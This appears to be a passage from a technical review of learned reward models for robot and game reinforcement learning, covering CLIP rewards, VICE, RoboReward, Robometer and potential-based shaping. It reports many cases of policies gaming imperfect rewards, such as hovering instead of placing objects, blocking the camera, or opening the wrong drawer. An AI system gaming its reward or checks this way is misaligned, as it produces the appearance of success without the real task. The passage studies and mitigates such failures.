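| Novelty alone | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

Together, the threshold and the single reward more than doubled the Minigrid score, though the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Full BiMI raised it further, but combining it with the novelty bonus did only slightly better than novelty alone. The combination helped more in Montezuma's Revenge, where it clearly beat either one alone. ELLM- showed the same pattern.

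In Crafter, BiMI's penalty for frequent rewards backfired by reducing the reward for drinking water, which players must do repeatedly to survive. Frequency alone doesn't show whether a reward comes too easily or the task requires the action often.

### A similarity reward without visible exploitation

Similarity rewards don't always fail. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained policies at Google DeepMind to find, lift and place objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an Android device. They used CLIP models without any further training on these environments. The reward model compared the current image with the requested goal and with a set of other goals, and calculated

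p = e^(s/τ) / Σ e^(s′/τ)

where s is the similarity to the requested goal, the sum runs over all the goals, and τ here is a constant that controls how sharply the formula separates them. If p exceeded a threshold, the policy received a reward of 1 and the attempt ended.

As the policies earned more of this reward, their true success also rose. The reward model consistently overestimated success, but Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget. They didn't test whether it would appear with longer training.

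Several features of the design may have helped. A single image was often enough to show success, so the order of events mattered less than in Huang and colleagues' walkthroughs. Ending the attempt at the first reward also prevented the policy from collecting more. The other goals made some wrong outcomes easier to reject. For example, if the policy opened Calendar instead of Clock, the image should match "Calendar" better. This works only if the wrong outcome is among those goals. If an object is held just above its destination, the requested goal might still be the best match.

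Between 200 million and 1.4 billion parameters, larger models also gave more accurate rewards and produced better policies. Describing the finished state, as in "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than "Open [TASK]", perhaps because it is more like the captions CLIP was trained on.

### Newer models and stricter thresholds

Newer vision-language models can answer a question about a video without computing a similarity score, but they still produce false positives. *VLAW* (2026) found that a robot reward model judged too many attempts successful when its yes-or-no answers were used alone. In a sample of 40 attempts, false positives fell sharply when an attempt counted as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. As in BiMI, the stricter threshold also adds some false negatives.

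*VLM-AR3L* (2026) combined absolute and relative rewards from vision-language models and tested them on Minecraft and other tasks. Absolute rewards tended to work well when a task had a clear measure of overall progress, and relative rewards were more reliable in long or visually ambiguous tasks. The combination was best or nearly best in most tasks.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, found that a recent model, Qwen3-VL, also rewards unfinished tasks. When they asked it whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg, its answer was often yes while the robot was still picking up the nut. A policy trained on these answers received increasing reward but never completed the task. RoboCLIP, which uses similarity scores, also failed to produce a successful policy in their comparison of reward models.

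Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its instruction. A second model proposes new wordings, and the software keeps one if it improves the following score on a few expert demonstrations:

true-negative rate + 0.01 × true-positive rate

The weights make avoiding false positives far more important than recognising successes. In a task that involved picking up a can and putting it in the right place, the false-positive rate on the demonstrations fell from 26.1% to 0%. The share of successes that the model recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%, yet the policy trained with the new instruction did much better. After about 100 attempts at putting a lid on a pot, a real robot's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

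These results support Huang and colleagues' advice to accept more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives, but only up to a point. An instruction that makes the model reject everything would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01 and give the policy nothing to learn from. The search rarely recovered once it reached such an instruction, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran it ten times for each task and kept the best result.

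## Robot success classifiers trained on pictures of the goal

OpenAI described the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object in its 2017 announcement of joint work with DeepMind on human preferences. It warned that the method performs only as well as the evaluators' intuition about which behaviour looks correct. In this case, the evaluators themselves chose wrongly.

A reward model can make the same kind of error even when every label is correct, because a policy can produce images that nobody has labeled. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, published alongside OpenAI's post, attributes the endless rallies in Pong to this problem. A robot's fixed success classifier is vulnerable to this from the start, because it never receives new labels.

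### From pictures to a reward

To train such a classifier, a person collects images of the finished task, such as a mug standing on a coaster, and images of failures. A neural network then learns to estimate the probability that an image s shows a success. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, use the logarithm of this probability as the reward at every step:

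r(s) = log p(success | s)

The formula comes from *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which treats success as an event that may or may not happen at each step. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so an attempt earns the highest total if success looks likely at every step. The policy therefore does best by reaching a successful-looking state early and staying there.

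The logarithm of the classifier's probability often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, so using it as the reward gives the policy useful partial credit. But it gives little extra reward for finishing the task. If the classifier scores an obvious failure at 0.01, a near-miss at 0.9 and a success at 0.99, the rewards are −4.6, −0.11 and −0.01. Moving from the failure to the near-miss gains 4.5 per step, and completing the task adds only 0.1 per step.

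How easily a policy can exploit the classifier depends on the failure examples in the training set. Suppose they all show the mug elsewhere on the table, with the coaster visible. The classifier can then separate success from failure by checking whether anything covers the coaster, so a robot arm held above it would count as success. Singh and colleagues write that a fixed classifier is safe only if its failure examples cover every state the policy could reach, and nobody can photograph all of those states.

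### The policy's own images as failures

Fu and colleagues' method, VICE, trains the classifier with the person's pictures as successes and images from the policy's own practice as failures, so a person doesn't need to collect failures. It keeps retraining the classifier as the policy learns. If the policy finds an image that the classifier wrongly scores highly, it returns to that image. The image then appears more often among the failures, and its score falls.

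The drawback is that a policy's images include its real successes, which VICE also treats as failures. The person's pictures partly make up for this. In a simplified version that draws equally from both sources, the best possible classifier gives an image the score

a / (a + b)

where a is how common that kind of image is among the person's pictures and b is how common it is among the policy's. An arm covering the coaster never occurs in the pictures, so it scores 0. If the policy always succeeds in the way the pictures show, a equals b and the score is 0.5. But a success that looks unlike any of the pictures also scores 0. VICE therefore needs many pictures, sometimes several thousand.

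The original VICE also needed millions of practice steps, too many for most real robots. Singh and colleagues adapted it to learn from stored experience as well as the latest attempts, which cut practice time to a few hours.

### Questions about the highest-scoring images

Singh and colleagues reduced the number of pictures by having a person label some images from the robot's recent practice as successes or failures. At fixed intervals, their software picks one image to be labeled, the one the classifier rates most likely to show a success. Only high-scoring images can be false positives, and the policy is already being trained to reach them. Picking the image the classifier is least sure about is common in such systems, but it didn't work well.

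In RAQ, which is this method on its own, a "no" gives the classifier a new hard negative. In the combined method, VICE-RAQ, the image already counts as a failure, so a "no" changes nothing and a "yes" adds the image to the pictures of success. The questions therefore keep real successes from being scored too low, while the policy's own images keep false positives down.

Singh and colleagues also made the reward smoother. A neural network's output can jump from almost 0 to almost 1 after a small change in the image, which gives the policy no partial credit on the way. They therefore trained the classifier on blends of success and failure images, labeling a blend of 70% success and 30% failure as 0.7. In simulation, this greatly helped with opening a door and picking up a ball but slightly hurt performance in pushing a mug.

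### Results against a fixed classifier

In tests on a real robot arm, Singh and colleagues gave each method 80 pictures of success per task. The robot practised for between 90 minutes and four hours, and the methods that rely on questions used 25 to 75 of them. The table shows success rates over 10 trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | RAQ | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
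| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book in an empty slot on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The fixed classifier was a poor reward, but the table doesn't show how often the policy exploited it and how often the policy simply failed to learn. In simulation, policies also failed in most runs of the two harder tasks when the reward was perfectly accurate but given only for success. Part of VICE-RAQ's advantage may therefore come from its smoother reward.

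The cloth task also produced a near-miss under a hand-written reward. Singh and colleagues rewarded the robot for moving its gripper close to the correct final position. The policy moved the gripper there in a straight line but didn't drape the cloth over the box. The reward formula had no information about the cloth, whereas a classifier given camera images could detect whether it was draped.

A person who answers from the camera image can still make the same mistake as OpenAI's evaluators. If the gripper hides the object, the person may answer "yes", and VICE-RAQ will add the misleading image to its examples of success. Someone standing beside the robot could check the object directly.

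### Treating the policy's images as unlabeled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that the policy's images shouldn't be labeled as failures. They studied GAIL, an adversarial imitation method that trains its classifier in much the same way as VICE. Early in training, nearly everything the policy does is a failure, so the labels are mostly right. Once the policy starts to succeed, the classifier can tell the policy's images from the expert's only by irrelevant details such as the lighting, and real successes earn too little reward.

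A reward model trained on a fixed labeled set can give too much reward to images of near-misses that the set doesn't cover, because nothing in its training lowers their scores.

Xu and Denil treat the policy's images as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. Let P be the known successes, U the policy's images and η the assumed share of successes in U. R¹ is the average loss, or penalty for error, when the images count as successes, and R⁰ is the average loss when they count as failures. Training minimises

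η R¹(P) + max(−β, R⁰(U) − η R⁰(P))

The first term encourages high scores for known successes. The difference R⁰(U) − η R⁰(P) estimates the loss on the policy's failures without needing labels for them. R⁰(U) is the loss from treating everything in U as a failure, and η R⁰(P) is the part of that loss caused by the successes in U, assuming that they look like those in P.

For example, suppose half of U are successes, and the classifier gives every success 0.9 and every failure 0.1. The usual loss for labelling an example a failure, −log(1 − p), is 2.303 for each success and 0.105 for each failure, so it averages 1.204 over U. Subtracting half of 2.303 leaves about 0.053, which is the failures' contribution (half of 0.105), so the successes in U no longer push the classifier towards lower scores.

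A true average loss can't be negative, but a large network can memorise P and push the estimate below zero. The max limits this, and β lets the estimate fall slightly below zero.

The designer also has to choose η. In a task where a simulated arm lifted an object, a low value made the classifier reject everything and a high value made it accept everything. A value of 0.5 worked best, but Xu and Denil note that the right value depends on the task and should rise as the policy improves. If η is 0.5 while the policy almost never succeeds, the loss pushes the classifier to accept some of the failures. Near-misses are likely candidates because they look most like the known successes.

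### Filtering out unfamiliar images

Xu and Denil used the same loss to repair reward models trained on a fixed labeled set. Here P contains all the labeled states, both good and bad, and the classifier D estimates whether the reward model r is reliable for a given image. The policy receives r(s) if D(s) is above 0.5 and no reward otherwise.

The experiments used a simulated walker and a simulated arm that lifted a banana-shaped object or stacked a red cube on a blue one. Without the filter, the walker learned to stand still in a walking pose. In the lifting task, the arm dropped the object but still earned a high reward because the gripper was outside the camera's view. In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects. This resembles the behavior of OpenAI's grasping hand, but human error can't explain it because the labels were the simulator's true rewards.

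The filter removed the reward in all three cases. Policies trained with it did about as well at lifting as policies trained on the true reward, and they also learned to stack the cubes. Another safeguard, taking the lowest score from several reward models, helped the walker only at first, because none of the models was reliable on the unfamiliar images. A filter that treated all the policy's images as unreliable gave too little reward in the lifting task.

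The experiments with GAIL also support Xu and Denil's explanation. As training went on, GAIL's classifier still accepted the expert demonstrations it had trained on, but it increasingly rejected other demonstrations by the same expert. The positive-unlabeled version accepted both sets and still rejected a separate set of failures. Policies trained with it nearly matched the expert at lifting. They beat GAIL by a wide margin at stacking but didn't reach the best possible performance there.

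However, the filter detects unfamiliar images, not failures. An image of a toy held just above a towel may look very similar to the labeled images, so the filter could leave the reward model's score unchanged.

### Success detectors that answer questions

The classifiers described so far each learned a single task. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) instead trained DeepMind's vision-language model Flamingo on clips labeled by people to answer questions such as "Did the robot successfully insert the medium gear?" The paper compared this model with a separate image classifier for each of six gear tasks. The next table gives the results for inserting the medium gear. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 50%.

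| Test clips | Separate classifier | Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Same camera as in training | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Different camera | 53.1% | 89.8% |
| Extra objects in the scene | 85.0% | 95.6% |

Flamingo was less accurate under familiar conditions, especially at judging whether a gear had been removed, but it did much better with a new camera angle. It did worse on first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks, where its balanced accuracy was 99% on the training videos but only 62% on new ones. The failure examples in this test were clips from just before an action took effect, so they often showed an unfinished attempt.

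Du and colleagues also used the detectors to select successful demonstrations for a policy to copy. Policies for inserting the large gear succeeded in 30% of trials when Flamingo selected the demonstrations and 33% when the separate classifier did. This is only weak evidence that Flamingo would make a safe reward, because the policy copied human demonstrations and was never trained with Flamingo's output as its reward. Du and colleagues call for a thorough study of false positives and false negatives before anyone uses such a detector as a reward.

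### Requiring a more confident yes

*VLAW* provides some of those numbers for a newer model, Qwen3-VL. The project trained a robot policy partly on attempts that a video model generated from the policy's planned actions. Qwen3-VL classified each attempt as a success or failure, and the project then trained the policy to imitate the ones it classified as successes.

The researchers labeled 40 attempts themselves and used them to compare the model's direct yes-or-no answers with the stricter rule, which requires a "yes" probability above 0.8:

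| Rule | Successes accepted | Successes missed | Failures accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| "Yes" above 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

The false-positive rate fell from 44% to 11%, while the share of real successes that were missed rose from 32% to 55%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with 26 correct classifications instead of 25. But the accepted attempts were better examples to copy, since 83% of them were real successes, up from 65%.

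Rejecting real successes does relatively little harm here because the video model can generate more attempts, whereas the policy copies every accepted failure. At the rates in the table, for 500 attempts with the same mix of successes and failures, the stricter rule would accept 125 successes and 25 failures, compared with about 188 successes and 100 failures for the direct answers.

The benefit shrinks when success is rare. Before this training, the policy drew a complete circle in only 22% of trials. If the error rates stayed the same, even the stricter rule would accept about 43 failures along with 50 real successes in 500 such attempts. The error rates are also uncertain. Two false positives among 18 failures are consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 1% to 35%.

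After two rounds of training, the average success rate across five tasks rose from 46% to 87%. Copying only successful real attempts raised it to 75%. *VLAW* doesn't report a policy trained with the direct answers, so the threshold's contribution is unknown.

*TOPReward* (2026) also uses the model's probabilities instead of its stated answer. The reward is the log-probability the model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether the robot has completed the task. This is much like Singh and colleagues' formula, but without training a classifier for the task. The researchers chose "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed attempts.

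If a generated video shows the wrong outcome, a reward model can judge the video correctly and still reward actions that fail on the real robot. Changing the reward model's threshold cannot correct this error. When *VLAW*'s video model had trained on its original data and, from the new tasks, only expert demonstrations, it showed 11 of 20 failed interactions as successes. After it also trained on the policy's own attempts, including failures, it made this mistake in 1 of the 20.

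## Robot reward models trained on near-miss examples

Reward models for robots need examples of failure to learn from, as *VLAW*'s video model did, but few are available. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot recordings, consists almost entirely of successful demonstrations. A reward model trained only on such recordings can get every example right by always giving the top score.

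### Why recorded failures are scarce

A language-model developer can generate bad answers in bulk, but a robot has to act out each failure in real time, and some failures would damage the robot or its surroundings. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, add that many researchers throw away the failures they do record, because they train policies by imitation and don't want the policies to copy mistakes.

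Tian and colleagues tested three reward models on recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites set tasks for robots and score the attempts from 0 to 100. They checked whether each model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the human evaluator. The models' rankings matched the evaluator's on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52–62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate recording, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards.

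One of the three, GVL, uses a general vision-language model (here GPT-5) to score the frames of a video, so the researchers could add examples of failure to its prompt. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Footage of real failures improved its agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks, and footage labeled with a reward for every moment improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. The failures came from the same tasks as the test videos, so the experiment doesn't show whether failures at one task help a model judge another task.

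Tian and colleagues argue that the many accidents vision-language models have seen in their web training data are a poor substitute for robot failures that people have judged. They also answer the objection that the models lack information no camera records, such as touch and force, by saying that people can judge these attempts without it. That isn't always true, since OpenAI's evaluators misjudged a grasp when they couldn't see depth. But the argument does suggest that missing sensors aren't the main problem.

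### Making near-misses out of successes

Lee and colleagues found a way to get failures without recording any. Their name RoboReward covers both a dataset and two reward models trained on it, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each example in the dataset consists of a video, an instruction and a score for the final state:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the task |
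| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements missing |
| 4 | Right place and intent, but one minor requirement missing |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

Every demonstration from Open X-Embodiment starts with a score of 5. One way to produce lower scores is to keep the video and change the instruction. Suppose a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. If the instruction had been to put the pepper on the shelf, the same video would show partial progress, because the robot moved the pepper. If the instruction had been to clean the pot, the video would show a failure.

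To create these instructions, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describes the video and plans a different way for the video to fall short for each score from 1 to 4. A small text model then writes the four instructions, and GPT-5 mini checks that they form a consistent scale. If they don't, the process starts again. Because all the instructions share one video, a reward model can't score them correctly from the video alone.

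The other way to make a near-miss example is to keep the instruction and cut the video short at an early, middle or late point. If a video of a robot putting a toy on a towel stops just before the toy comes down, the last frame shows the toy held above the towel, as in the monkey video that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored 5 out of 5. When Lee and colleagues prompted Gemini to describe the monkey video, its description included the gripper lowering the monkey and "placing the toy onto the cloth", which the video did not clearly show. Gemini also gave a 5 for a drawer that had stayed shut, and described the robot dragging the box by its handle. The researchers suspect that its output reflects how such a task usually goes rather than what happened in the video.

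Finally, GPT-5 mini checks whether each new example's proposed score fits the scale, using one frame per second of the video plus the last frame. Only examples that pass stay in the dataset. This removes many wrong labels, but it may also remove some of the most useful near-misses, because a correct label fails whenever GPT-5 mini misreads the video.

The prompt for planning the new instructions forbids phrases such as "release the gripper" at scores 2 to 4, and it allows holding or releasing an object at the end to count as a minor requirement. A reward model therefore has to learn the difference between a held toy and a released one mainly from the shortened videos and real attempts. The real attempts, which RoboArena supplied with human scores, account for 7,337 of the 45,072 training examples.

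### Results on RoboRewardBench

The test set, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples whose original tasks don't appear in the training set. One person checked each label and discarded the example if the score was wrong. Models are evaluated by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score and the correct one. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 and always answering 5 would give 2.0.

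Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, including these:

| Model | Error on all test sets | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025 preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 0.887 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (2025) | 0.892 | 0.847 |
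| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (2025) | 0.906 | 1.002 |

Each RoboReward model started as a Qwen3-VL model of the same size. None of the general-purpose models is newer than December 2025, so the ranking is about a year old. GPT-5 mini may have placed second partly because it helped write and check the labels. But that can't be the whole explanation, because it also beat GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 on RoboArena, where people gave the scores.

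The results vary widely around the average. On recordings from one two-armed robot, RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394, worse than the 1.085 of the model it started from.

Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model on three versions of the data to find out what the added failures contributed. The top row shows the original model for comparison.

| Training data | Error on all test sets | Error on RoboArena |
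|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL 4B) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus new instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus new instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without the added failures made the model much worse overall than the original. It had probably learned to give high scores to anything that looked like a demonstration, since every demonstration in its training data was scored 5. Adding the new instructions reversed most of this decline, and adding the shortened videos brought the error below that of the original model.

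On RoboArena, however, the added failures made almost no difference. RoboArena is the only test set with failures that robot policies produced themselves. In the others, the low-scoring examples were made with the same two techniques as the training data. The experiment is strong evidence that artificial near-misses help a model recognise other artificial near-misses, but much weaker evidence that they help with real ones. Lee and colleagues interpret the result more favorably. They argue that RoboArena uses a single type of robot, which its own training examples already cover well, so the artificial failures matter mainly for other robots and scenes.

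The error measure also doesn't distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low. If a near-miss should score 4, a 3 and a 5 both count as an error of 1, but only the 5 gives a policy full reward for unfinished work.

### Training a real robot arm

A trial on a real robot gives more direct evidence, because neither the tasks nor the settings appeared in the training data. Lee and colleagues took a policy trained on demonstrations and let it practise for 6,000 steps. Each attempt lasted up to 70 steps and earned a single reward at the end. RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored attempts from 1 to 5, while a person gave 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

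| Reward | Move the toy monkey onto the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

On the toy task, the policy trained with Gemini's scores succeeded twice in 20 trials, compared with once before training. Full marks for a hovering toy could explain why it improved so little, but Lee and colleagues don't report how often that error occurred during practice or whether the policy ended up hovering. The policy trained with RoboReward's scores did clearly better, with ten successes. The human-trained policy had fifteen, but the difference between ten and fifteen could be due to chance.

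In simulation, too, more accurate reward models generally produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy on a fixed set of videos and policy performance. This supports using a benchmark to choose between reward models, at least when the differences in accuracy are large.

### Robometer's comparisons

RoboReward needs a score for every example, and failed attempts are hard to score. In a successful demonstration, one can assume that progress rises steadily, so frame t of T gets a progress value of t/T. But in a failed attempt, the robot may get halfway, drop the object and pick it up again. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing attempts, because one can tell that a success was better than a failure without deciding how much progress the failure made.

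The method resembles the comparisons used for Atari, except that the winner of each pair is set in advance. Some pairs show a success and a failure at the same task. Others show two different tasks, and the software picks one of the two instructions. The video that matches it wins, and every frame of the other gets a progress value of 0, however well the robot performed. The third kind pairs part of a successful video with a version of that part played partly or wholly backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

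Robometer also starts from Qwen3-VL 4B. It takes eight frames from each of two videos and predicts which video is better. The penalty is −log q, where q is the probability it assigned to the correct answer. The Atari reward models scored each clip separately, but Robometer processes both videos together, which made its rankings of attempts much more accurate in Liang and colleagues' tests. It also learns to estimate progress and the probability of success at each frame of a single video, and these estimates become the reward. The training set has over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including many failures that no one had scored.

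The next table shows what the comparisons and failures added on recordings outside the training set. The ranking score is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of attempts | Average gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
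| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, plus failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Correlation with time, a common test for robot reward models, hardly changes here, although the ranking score doubles. A model can track a successful attempt almost perfectly from start to finish and still give a failure nearly the same final score. A test that uses only successful videos can't detect this.

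RoboReward 4B had a ranking score of 0.50 on the same recordings, and the 8B version 0.47. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data alone, it scored 0.55, so the training method accounts for part of Robometer's lead and the larger dataset for the rest. The Robometer trained on RoboReward's data also had an error of 0.75 on RoboRewardBench, compared with 0.85 for RoboReward 4B, though RoboReward 8B still did better.

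When Liang and colleagues train Robometer's estimate of success, they leave out frames in which the robot has almost finished, because it is often unclear whether these frames show a completed task. This avoids wrong labels, but the estimate also gets little direct training on near-misses.

### Top marks for the wrong object

Liang and colleagues then used both reward models to train a robot arm to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The policy succeeded in 20% of trials before training. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes of practice, it succeeded in 55% of trials with RoboReward 4B and 85% with Robometer. The researchers also counted how many of the successes that each model reported during practice were real:

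| Reward model | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B | 6 | 45 |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 |

Of the 51 attempts that RoboReward accepted, 45 were failures. It often gave 5 out of 5 when the robot had handled the wrong object. This is surprising because its training data include videos paired with instructions about a different object, which should get a 1. Those examples evidently didn't prevent the error in a new, crowded scene.

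This set-up was harder for RoboReward, which had learned to score complete attempts. Here a score of 5 also ended the attempt, so the software had to request scores repeatedly while the robot was still working. Repeated checks make an error more likely. If a model wrongly gives a 5 in 1% of checks, and an attempt involves 30 independent checks, about 26% of failed attempts will end as false successes. Robometer's training prepared it for this use, and an attempt ended only when Robometer's estimated probability of success passed 0.6.

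In a harder, two-stage task, the robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. The original policy often dropped the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this a 5, which moved the robot on to the lid. After training with RoboReward, the policy often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%. With Robometer, the success rate rose to 70%.

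Robometer's zero false positives apply to one task and one training run. In a test by Liang and colleagues, with 100 attempts at seven tasks, a rule based on Robometer's estimates missed an average of 23% of failures and flagged 30% of successes as failures. For RoboReward 4B, the figures were 31% and 37%. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues optimized policies against both models and measured the results independently. They found that Robometer rated the wrong drawer as highly as the right one.

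### Progress scores or a yes-or-no answer

Both projects reward progress as well as success, so unfinished attempts can earn some reward. Lee and colleagues chose to do this after an experiment with three simulated tasks. They trained one reward model to predict success or failure, another to predict progress from 0 to 1, and a third to predict progress on a five-step scale. Policies trained with either progress model improved almost as fast as those trained with the simulator's true result, while those trained with the success-or-failure model did much worse.

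The true result was also a yes-or-no reward, so the format can't have been the problem. A likelier cause is that when a yes-or-no model misjudges an attempt, the reward is as wrong as it can be, while a progress model may be wrong by only one point out of five. The two progress scores worked about equally well, and Lee and colleagues chose the five-point scale because people can apply it more consistently.

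The disadvantage is that a policy can earn a lot without ever succeeding. Suppose one policy always ends with a 4. Another succeeds with probability p and otherwise gets a 1, so its average is

5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

The second policy earns more only if p is above 75%. The best policy in the toy trial succeeded exactly 75% of the time, so if its failures all scored a 1, this scale would rate it no higher than a policy that narrowly failed every time. In practice, a policy that already reaches a 4 may soon reach a 5 by chance, and the higher score then favors finishing the task. The risk that a policy settles into near-misses is greatest when the last step is much harder than the rest.

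Huang and colleagues found that rewards for partly correct play in Montezuma's Revenge did more harm than good. This seems to contradict the robot results, but their policies collected those rewards during play, while RoboReward normally gives a single reward at the end of an attempt. A robot policy can therefore settle for a near-miss, but it can't collect the reward for it repeatedly within an attempt.

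### When progress payments cancel

Rewards during an attempt can speed up learning. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to give these rewards without changing which policy is best. In one of their examples of what can go wrong, a simulated bicycle earned a reward for moving towards its goal but lost nothing for moving away, so the policy learned to ride in small circles near the start.

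Their solution, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which could be a progress score. When a step takes the policy from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving forward earns a payment, and moving back costs one. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted payments add up to

γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start)

because the potential of every state in between is added once and subtracted once. If the potential at the end of every attempt is set to 0, only −Φ(start) remains. The policy can't influence where it starts, so the payments raise or lower the total for all policies equally. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other payment for moving between states can guarantee this in every environment.

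An invented example shows the difference. A toy on its mat has a potential of 0, and a toy held above the towel has a potential of 0.8. Each move takes one step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Putting the toy down on the towel earns a task reward of 1 and ends the attempt. The table gives the total discounted reward for three policies that start with the toy on the mat.

| Extra payment | Place the toy | Hover forever | Move back and forth forever |
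|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Progress score at every step | 1.7 | 8.0 | 4.2 |
| Increases in progress only | 1.7 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy receives the progress score at every step, hovering is worth almost five times as much as finishing. Rewarding only increases in the score removes the reward for hovering, but the policy can still collect reward by moving the toy back and forth, as happened with the bicycle. With shaping, lifting the toy over the towel adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Moving it back one step later subtracts 0.8, or 0.72 after discounting, so the loop yields no net reward. Hovering subtracts 0.08 per step, and these discounted losses eventually add up to the same 0.72.

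If the designer forgets to set the final potential to 0, the policy can keep its reward for a near-miss. For example, if time runs out while the toy is above the towel, the policy keeps its 0.72, which is nearly as much as it would get for a success. RoboReward's score at the end of an attempt has the same effect, because no later reward cancels it.

Robometer's training runs used a simpler safeguard. In the bowl task, the reward at each step was the predicted progress, a number between 0 and 1, minus 1. Hovering at a progress of 0.9 therefore lost 0.1 per step, or 20 over 200 steps before discounting, while a success ended the losses. In the two-stage task, each step of the first stage carried a penalty of 2, so moving on to the second stage was always better. These penalties remove the incentive to linger, but they also make a false success more attractive, because it ends the losses or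 opens the next stage just as a real one does.

A bad progress score does surprisingly little harm when it is used for shaping. Even if a hovering toy had a potential as high as 1, the best policy would still be to put the toy down, though training might take longer to find it. But this holds only if the task reward of 1 goes to real successes. A simulator can check where the toy is, whereas in the bowl and corn experiments the reward model both scored progress and judged success.

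## A robot that learned to open the wrong drawer

Robometer accepted no failures in the bowl task, but it did worse in a later study. Luo and colleagues trained policies against Robometer and RoboReward in a simulator that records where every object ends up. With either reward model, the policies succeeded more often but also acted on the wrong object more often. A developer who checked only the reward model's accuracy and the policy's success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-object actions.

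### The drawer task

A simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it starts partly open. If the robot fails and pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further, the attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure. Every remaining failure counts as "other", and in most of these the robot makes little progress.

The robot uses a diffusion policy, which refines random numbers step by step into a short sequence of arm movements. It generates 75 of these sequences per attempt. Luo and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate demonstrations, then chose a cabinet layout in which it succeeded only some of the time. In 512 test attempts, it opened the middle drawer 17.2% of the time and had a wrong-drawer failure 14.1% of the time.

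Each reinforcement learning run then consisted of 40 rounds of 126 attempts, with one reward at the end of each attempt. Robometer received the instruction "open the middle drawer" and eight frames from a camera that the policy didn't use. The reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame.

In the control runs, the reward came from the simulator. It was 0 if the middle drawer ended up closed, 1 if it was open by 54 mm or more, and proportional to the opening in between. The starting policy, training method and number of attempts were the same, so any consistent difference in the results comes from the reward.

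### Success and failure rose together

The table shows how the two rates changed during training, in percentage points. Robometer's own recipe is the reward that Liang and colleagues used for the bowl.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
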